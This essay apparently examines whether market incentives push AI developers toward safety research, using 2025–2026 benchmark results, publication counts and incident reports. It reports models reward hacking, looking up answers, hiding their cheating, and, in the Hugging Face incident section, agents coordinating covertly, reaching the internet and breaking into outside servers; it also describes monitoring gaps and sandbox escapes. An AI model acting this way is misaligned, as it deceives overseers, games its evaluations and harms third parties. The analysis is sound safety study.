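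In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the cheating rate reached 100% on some tasks where the model could see the code that scored it.

Anthropic tests for cheating by giving models coding problems that have no honest solution, so a model can pass only by cheating. An online summary of its results, *Reward Hacking*, gives a cheating rate of 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. When the instructions told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20%. The later model also cheated less on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. These are real improvements, but a customer who told the later model not to cheat would still find that it cheated in one of every five attempts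 at such coding problems. Such measurements are also easy to get wrong. Anthropic (2025) had to correct the figures for impossible tasks that it first published for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

A different test showed the fault getting worse. Naman Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an experiment by Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. Its researchers used SWE-bench, a family of tests made from real bugs in public software. Because programmers have already fixed these bugs, an agent can sometimes find the answer online or in the project's history. The researchers ran the tests once in the ordinary way and once with the history removed and internet access restricted. On the version covering several programming languages, with each model at its highest listed effort setting, they obtained these scores:

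| Model | Ordinary test | Restricted test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the ordinary score rose by about 15 points, but only 6 points of that gain remained under the restrictions (both figures are calculated from unrounded scores). When Jain and his colleagues used a model to audit Opus 4.8's work on a harder version of the test, they found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, depended even more on such access, and its score on that version fell from 74.7% to 54.0% under the restrictions.

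Customers may not object to this behaviour, since a programmer whose bug already has a published fix would probably be glad if the agent found it. But it misleads people who choose a model by its score, and they have no easy way to notice. The Cursor figures are therefore weak evidence that the products got worse, because an action that counts as cheating in a test can still be useful in a product.

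Clearer cheating continued into June 2026, when METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks at the highest rate of any publicly released model it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide that it had done so. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

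By the end of the year, newer models from the same two developers were doing much better in another outside test. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, reported reward-hacking rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five recent Anthropic and OpenAI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same evaluation. All four companies sell to programmers, so customer demand alone can't explain the difference. Gray Swan says it pays for its own public tests and controls the findings. But it sells services to all four developers, and according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, one of its founders sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

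These tests differ too much for their results to show a single downward trend. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave models tasks that involved software tools and allowed shortcuts, and found reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. On Anthropic's impossible problems, a later and more capable Claude model cheated more than a third of the time. Developers are also adding to the problem through training while they work to reduce it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the reinforcement learning used to improve models' reasoning substantially increases their tendency to exploit badly specified tasks.

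A falling rate could also mean that models are hiding their cheating better, though there is some evidence against this so far. MIRI reports that 72% of cheating episodes in Thaman's benchmark included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases. METR found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating mildly reassuring but warned, as quoted by The Decoder, that much better behaviour in future models could be a sign that they "have learned to evade detection".

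Two experiments at Anthropic show how cheating could persist where users don't see it. In the first, from 2025, researchers taught a model to cheat on programming tasks and then tried to correct it with RLHF. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model then appeared aligned in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. In the second, from August 2026, researchers trained a version of Claude on the most defective practice tasks they could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains that this model behaved like an ordinary Claude on requests unrelated to tests or grading, but misbehaved when it could see that it was being graded. The first experiment shows that training on people's approval can remove a fault from conversations and leave it in other work. Neither experiment shows that commercial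 products cheat where users don't see it, because the researchers produced both models deliberately.

The best-supported conclusion is that the leading developers' newest models cheat less on some tests than their predecessors. Nobody has tracked the same faults across several generations of models with a method that would also detect well-hidden faults.

### Which faults feedback corrects

Commercial feedback corrects a fault most reliably when the person giving it has already suffered the consequences. A programmer whose software crashes knows within minutes that the agent's work was bad, and has good reason to report it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend rates the answer before speaking to the friend and, if the friendship ends, may never connect that to the advice. Advertising falls between the two, because customers choose a product before they receive it but can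 complain afterwards.

The effect of user feedback also depends on whom a fault harms. A political campaign may be satisfied with a model that misleads voters, and its feedback will strengthen that fault unless the deception loses the campaign votes or brings legal penalties.

Developers would probably get less support for flattery if they asked users a month later how the advice had turned out than if they relied on a thumbs-up button. But those answers would be slower and more expensive to collect, and a rival that used immediate ratings might have the more popular chatbot in the meantime. Developers can also test for sycophancy without asking users, as Cheng and colleagues did by comparing models' verdicts with those of Reddit readers. Such tests can reveal the problem, but the company still needs a reason to accept lower approval from its users in order to fix it.

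None of these studies measures research spending. OpenAI could spend heavily on reducing sycophancy even though its users reward it. The lower rates of cheating in OpenAI's newest coding models might come from a large research programme or from a few inexpensive fixes to its training tasks.

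## What business customers ask for and what companies research

The people who rated flattering chatbots in Cheng's experiments had little at stake. A bank buying an AI agent answers to regulators and may refuse an agent it can't trust. If enough businesses do the same, developers have a reason to pay for research on steerable AI even when individual users don't ask for it. Interviews and adoption figures give some idea of what businesses want, but it is harder to tell how developers respond, because most of the evidence is counts of published papers.

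### Cautious buyers with little to go on

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, is based on dozens of interviews with developers, business users, investors and officials. People in the industry generally expect businesses to become their most lucrative customers. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI expects them to provide about 40% of its revenue by 2030.

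Established businesses tend to be careful because they have to comply with regulations and their IT and security departments monitor what they install. A company that runs critical infrastructure could face legal claims if an AI system disrupted it. Gertz and Kilcrease write that such customers will want "total assurance" that they understand how a model works before they let it make decisions. This demand could lead developers to compete to show that their models are reliable and that people can understand why they act as they do.

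That supports the customer-demand argument, but only as a forecast by people who know the market. The interviews don't show how much extra any business has paid for a more steerable model, or whether any turned down a cheaper one.

A cautious business may also buy no AI at all. Gertz and Kilcrease cite US Census Bureau surveys in which 18% of businesses used AI for any business function, and only slightly more expected to be using it within six months. The adoption rate alone doesn't show why the other 82% didn't use AI, since a bakery, for example, may have no use for it however reliable it is. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest that legal and security teams forbid some uses and limit others to low-risk tasks, and that some firms don't understand the technology well enough to adopt it. If many businesses avoid AI because they distrust it, developers could earn a lot by overcoming that distrust.

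However, a business that would gladly pay for a safer model may not be able to identify one. Developers publish a *model card* describing each new model's abilities and test results, but every company writes these differently and mainly for technical readers. METR and the research institute Epoch AI publish independent assessments, again mostly for researchers. A hospital would struggle to tell from these documents which of two products is more likely to misbehave when used there. Gertz and Kilcrease think buyers may end up with a riskier product than they wanted, or give up on buying one.

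Suppose a reliable agent is worth $100,000 a year to a business and an unreliable one $20,000, and half the agents on sale are reliable. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay about $60,000, the average. If a reliable agent costs $70,000 a year to provide, its developer loses money and stops offering it. Once buyers realise this, they will pay only $20,000. Nobody sells reliable agents, even though every buyer would pay enough for one they knew was reliable. Economists call this *adverse selection*. Warranties and trusted independent tests can prevent it, and large developers have reputations to protect, so real markets don't necessarily go this far.

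Insurers might help buyers tell good products from bad ones, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But Gertz and Kilcrease report that some major insurers have started to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't quantify the risks. A few companies sell policies specifically for AI, but this market is still underdeveloped.

Consumers have little reason to pay for a product that reduces risks to society at large. Governments are probably even more cautious than businesses and more likely to care about catastrophes, but they may also press a developer to remove safeguards. Gertz and Kilcrease say a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over removing safeguards.

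Developers also use some models only internally, and may think these need fewer safeguards. But a developer whose engineers rely on its own model is itself harmed by that model's hidden faults, and it can examine the model more closely than any customer could.

### What three developers published from 2022 to 2024

If developers follow these incentives, they should publish more on some safety topics than on others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared what developers had published with what they had reason to study. They found 80 papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published from January 2022 to July 2024, that contained technical research on developing AI that is unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. They sorted each paper into the category that fitted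 it best, and asked whether work in that category would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful.

| Topic | Papers | Main commercial considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Makes products more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining models from their internal workings) | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may speed up development |
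| Robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators and supports claims of safety |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Could make agents less capable |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more dependable |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 2 | Unlikely to improve products soon |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
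| Model organisms (building misaligned models to study them) | 1 | Could cause alarm or legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Hard to say which developer is to blame for a failure |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Could allow wider use of untrusted models |

The first four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have a fairly clear reason to work on each of them. Honesty fits this pattern less well, because Delaney and colleagues found only three papers on it even though they thought it would be extremely valuable to companies. Some of the research may have been too theoretical to interest companies, or companies may have kept useful results to themselves.

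The largest category includes improvements to RLHF, which can make a product better within months. It also includes debate and other methods for supervising AI whose work people can't easily check, and these may take years to become useful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the RLHF improvements because they bring benefits sooner and more reliably. The count of 31 papers is therefore a poor measure of how much companies were doing on the part of the steering problem that customers can't see.

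Companies can also leave a gap in research they do a lot of if they have a conflict of interest. Delaney and colleagues worried that developers would design safety evaluations that were too easy to pass, and that outside testers might do the same to keep developers as clients. They thought governments and philanthropists should consider supporting this work no matter how much of it companies were doing.

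Delaney and colleagues expected little change in companies' incentives to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and thought these topics might progress slowly without outside help. At least one developer, Anthropic, has since continued with model organisms, and deliberately trained two cheating models in 2025 and 2026. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the method and might pursue it even against a company's usual incentives. The count of zero for multi-agent safety was too low, because the search missed DeepMind's published tests of cooperation between AI agents for reasons such as the words in their titles.

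Delaney and colleagues left employees' values out of the analysis, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks. They also weren't sure whether commercial incentives or Anthropic's particular history explained why that company wrote most of the interpretability papers. It is therefore unknown how many of the 80 papers were motivated by safety.

### Companies and universities compared

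Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition of safety and included universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

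By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. Other researchers also cited the companies' work much more. Strauss and colleagues object to the companies' choice of topics. They found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and neglected how products behave once people use them. When they used two AI models to sort the papers on testing, only about 15% to 35% were classed as dealing substantively with products in use. Only four papers in the database were about moderation and filtering, which developers rely on heavily.

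They also searched the titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-risk subjects. About 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies' papers matched. The percentages for each subject in this table are out of their totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
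| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Relative to their output, companies published twice as much as universities on accuracy, which customers care about because mistakes cost them money. Universities published almost three times as much on misinformation, which often harms people other than the customer. Commercial incentives would produce roughly this pattern.

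Companies and universities gave about the same small share of their attention to sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking. If companies were neglecting these hidden failures, universities were too. Outside researchers have their own careers and funders to consider, and they don't automatically study whatever companies leave out.

Six company papers are too few to support a precise comparison. Keyword searching is also crude, because it could count a paper on helping students write persuasive essays as research on behavioural risk. Only 38% of the papers in that row also met Strauss and colleagues' definition of safety and reliability research.

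Strauss and colleagues give two explanations for the gaps. The first is commercial: developers have detailed records of how people use their products, but these could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and so expose the developers to lawsuits. Developers therefore have a rational motive not to publish the records, and outsiders who want to study the same problems can't get the data. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving independent researchers controlled access, with some legal protection for companies that cooperate.

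The second explanation is that people worried about existential risk have shaped the companies' research. They see the model itself as the main source of danger, so researchers study its goals and abilities more than its present uses. Strauss and colleagues regard this as a distraction from harms that are already happening, but the same research may be exactly what is needed to solve the steering problem. If Strauss and colleagues are right about why companies do this research, the profit motive alone would probably have produced less of it.

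A peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), uses the same 1,178 papers, so it adds no evidence about what companies have published since March 2025.

### Why publication counts mislead

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) gives a newer but much rougher count, covering publications up to the end of 2025. It includes 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's online index. A language model judged from the titles alone which were about safety. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

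This doesn't show that Anthropic was doing less safety research. As the author suggests, staff working on products such as Claude Code may have started publishing more. The safety share of a company's blog could fall even if its safety research doubled. OpenAI's 59 posts also cover ten years, so a few posts could change the trend.

Titles are also a poor guide to the purpose of research. OpenAI announced InstructGPT under the title *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which a reader could classify as either safety research or product development. A count with a single "safety" category mixes work that makes current products more reliable with work that might be useful only for much more capable systems.

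Companies also choose which results to publish. A commenter on the forum copy of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that leading developers rarely share research that improves their best models, but many still publish commercially useful safety work. Suppose a company completes 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety then makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research.

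Published work can also understate how much safety research companies do. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may withhold safety research because it would help attackers, or because it also improves products and would help rivals. They thought this was especially likely for robustness research. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at DeepMind, which may have been holding back papers for competitive reasons. A change in how much a company publishes may therefore reflect a change in secrecy rather than in research priorities.

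Sources differ on who leads AI safety research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the top producers of AI safety articles, with Carnegie Mellon first when only highly cited articles count. In Strauss and colleagues' data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more safety citations than any of the six universities, including Carnegie Mellon.

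Differences in coverage probably explain some of this. The main database that Strauss and colleagues used contained nothing by Anthropic, so they collected its work from its website. Their data also lacked the final InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised their total for OpenAI's generative AI research from 17,709 citations by almost three quarters.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing

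How a company allocates computing power can be a better guide to its priorities than its papers, because chips assigned to one team aren't available to another. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

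*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company's Superalignment team never received anything close to that share, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for more between budgets. In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had stopped its more ambitious projects.

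Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which supports the general complaint but not the exact numbers. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received only around 1% to 2% of the computing power, on the oldest hardware.

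The wording of the pledge makes it hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The four years don't end until July 2027. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety, without limiting it to Superalignment. By that description, computing power that other teams used to test products before release might also count.

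The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company secured another 900 over the next four years, it could keep its promise with 20 units, or 2% of the total.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Fortune (2024) named eight other safety researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who had both worked on InstructGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, said the resignations had decimated OpenAI's AGI safety researchers.

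Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. According to Kahn, they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical methods for making future models safe. A company that follows commercial incentives would probably make the same choice, since tests of its next product are immediately useful.

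Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more computing power. He stopped working at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and most of the sources said the shortage then got worse, although one said it had existed from the start. If most of them are right, the team lost resources because of a shift in internal politics, without any change in what customers wanted. Safety-motivated research inside a company can lose resources this way even when the company has publicly promised to fund it.

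### Staff, money and two forecasts

Staff figures are also imprecise. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, cites a 2025 estimate of about 600 full-time technical researchers in organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety, and about 500 people working on governance. It also cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of several thousand people, which includes researchers at major developers and universities. The totals don't separate developers' staff from outsiders. Headcounts will become harder to interpret as AI systems do more of the research.

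Some outside funding is easier to identify. Delaney and colleagues report that the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to provide mathematical guarantees of safety. This is one of the fields they thought companies had little reason to enter. Cotra guessed in 2021 that all alignment research outside commercial feedback projects cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Neither these figures nor the reported shares of OpenAI's computing come from a developer's audited accounts.

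With such poor data, it is hard to judge two forecasts that Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, made in a written debate in December 2022. Christiano expected spending on alignment to be 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano also thought concern about the risks would delay AI development by three to six months if the danger was significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case where things were going badly.

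The 16% of company papers on safety and reliability would fit Christiano's forecast, as would OpenAI's original promise, while the 1% to 2% of computing that Superalignment reportedly received would fit Alfour's. But a share of papers doesn't measure investment, and Superalignment's share of computing leaves out what other OpenAI teams used for alignment. Christiano's forecast also allowed spending to rise as the risks became more obvious, so a low figure in 2024 wouldn't refute it.

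Alignment's share of "total investment" depends heavily on what counts as investment. According to Gertz and Kilcrease, the largest US cloud companies planned in early 2026 to spend $660 billion on AI data centres. If that counts, even 5% for alignment would be $33 billion. If only research staff and their experiments count, 5% would be much less, and a company could reach 5% without spending more on alignment.

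Alfour doubted that the money would achieve much in any case. He thought funders found it very hard to recognise good alignment research, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell it from work funded to protect a company's image after a small accident. Christiano expected that he and Alfour would disagree about what counted as progress. He thought using AI assistants to help people supervise other AI systems might be real progress, and suspected that Alfour would disagree. Developers already have commercial reasons to build such assistants, so if that work counts, they could be spending a substantial amount on alignment even if they fund little research beyond what customers will pay for.

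## What developers did after failures in 2025 and 2026

A developer gives up much less by publishing a paper than by halting work on its best model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training or products after their models did things that nobody had asked for. These delays give some indication of how much each company will sacrifice when a system proves hard to steer. They are better evidence than OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o in 2025, which only required going back to an older version.

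### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had reduced their usual safeguards. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents instead left messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. The model most responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

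Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who had proposed sandwiching in 2021. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions. In a summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

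This was reward hacking on an unusual scale. Many agents already had the expected answer but believed that the scorer also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Very hard tasks seem to have made the others more reckless. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident came from those 198.

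OpenAI already had tools that would have helped. It monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

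Customers therefore had much better protection than OpenAI's own test systems did. That fits the customer-demand argument, but it also shows that customer demand doesn't extend to incidents like this one, which affected no customer data and interrupted no product. Hugging Face had no part in the test but was broken into anyway, so its loss was an externality. OpenAI had a selfish reason to respond, since the agents also gained full control of one of its research clusters.

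### What the companies stopped, and what it cost

OpenAI was also worried that summer about Astra, its next flagship model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains OpenAI's response to both problems.

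On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers its response and several measures it had taken earlier in the year. Three news reports cover later events: The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

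| Developer, 2026 | What it held back | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Training of Mythos Preview, which it took back to an earlier point | Signs of reward hacking | Three days of lost training |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training tasks | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them | About a month |
| Anthropic, from April | Most new product features; it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Growing exposure to attack | Until early summer for most teams |
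| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training tasks | The incidents it reported in July | Several weeks; a few tasks for longer |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended |
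| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next main model | To improve security and alignment; no incident | At least six weeks |

Most of the pauses were short. In August OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning but restarted it on 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). Its September pause ended on 1 October. Anthropic has scheduled the delayed training for January and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

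The companies have published few cost figures. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delays may have cost far more, but that depends on how much an earlier release would have earned.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If the monitored work made up a quarter of the company's computing, monitoring would add about 5% to the total. The 20% estimate isn't comparable with the 20% of its computing that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team. Still, a company that adds this much computing to its most important work is accepting a noticeable alignment tax.

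GPT-6.1 Astra is the case closest to the steering problem, because an agent that doesn't stay within its authorised scope isn't doing what its user intends. OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from an October release. But many customers would eventually have noticed an agent that overstepped its permissions, and some might have sued. OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to sell it, so the decision doesn't show how the company would treat a fault that customers would never discover.

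### Who found the faults

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the messages. They repaired the damaged system, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

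Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 20 July the company connected the alarm to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites an August talk in which OpenAI said it learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that they had already been cancelled.

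Anthropic took even longer to find its first incident, which happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Casar complains in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He is a critic, but Anthropic itself writes that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. In a later assessment, Anthropic also admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

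OpenAI's disclosure of its failure is a good example of a spillover. It embarrassed the company but helped a rival, Anthropic, find failures of its own. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered also benefited, and none of them paid OpenAI. A company interested only in profit would have had little reason to publish so much detail if Hugging Face had not already made the attack public.

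Anthropic's staff caught February's reward hacking early. They noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April they flagged over 10% of the training tasks in use and returned each to training only after it was fixed. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. It also acknowledges that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings, so models kept training on faulty tasks.

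In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside organizations, METR and Redwood, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

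OpenAI requested the investigation of the Hugging Face incident but limited it to 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so it did not cover the warnings of May and June. The investigators were unpaid, so a non-profit's donors covered part of the cost of understanding a company's failure.

### Containment and research

In its full technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) divides its plan into four parts: securing its research systems, monitoring what models are reasoning about, improving their alignment, and responding faster to incidents. Only the alignment work tries to change what a model would do if it could get away with it. The other three parts are containment, which limits the damage a badly steered model can do or gives staff a chance to intervene.

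It made sense to work on containment first, because it works on existing models and a company can tell within weeks whether agents still escape. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped several times, and the company repaired the faults they had exploited. These repairs made the next escape harder but did not reduce the agents' tendency to attempt one.

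OpenAI's alignment work concentrates on what went wrong in July. The company is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and to stay within their permissions throughout long tasks. Customers would pay for all of this, since a business that leaves an agent running overnight wants it to stop when it gets stuck. OpenAI also says it is developing general techniques, because future incidents may not resemble the one in July.

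Anthropic did the clearest research. It deliberately trained a model to cheat, using 80 faulty tasks from its own collection. In simulations of that summer's incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it also tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several models that Anthropic sells did nothing as severe. Anthropic concluded that enough cheating in training can lead a model to carry out long series of harmful actions. It published the finding, so any rival can use it.

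METR wants outsiders to do more work of this kind. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs caused an incident and whether the developer's planned remedy would fix the cause. These could take weeks or months and would require deep access to a company's systems. A developer has less reason to pay for them once containment has ended the immediate problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, thought even containment was incomplete. He told Fortune (2026) in September that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing".

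It is harder to say whether research budgets grew. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety, and OpenAI confirms that it moved staff, but not how many. The 150 engineers at Anthropic are a poor measure because they came from product teams, worked on security, reliability and privacy, and moved months before the company knew of any incident. By late November Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities and moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. That move is a better sign of new spending on alignment, although the figure doesn't show how many of them do research or how long they will stay.

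If companies respond to incidents by spending more on research, outside work on the same faults becomes less valuable. Evidence from 2026 suggests this effect would be strongest for containment and for faults that have already caused an incident.

### Reasons other than profit

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors gave them a reason to look careful, but also wanted growth. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how the two companies took opposite positions in mid-August. Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause. The companies had similar customers and plans but reached different public conclusions, so commercial pressure alone can't have decided the matter.

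The developers' actions were more similar than their public statements suggested. Anthropic also suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks that summer, but it didn't describe this as a pause on its models.

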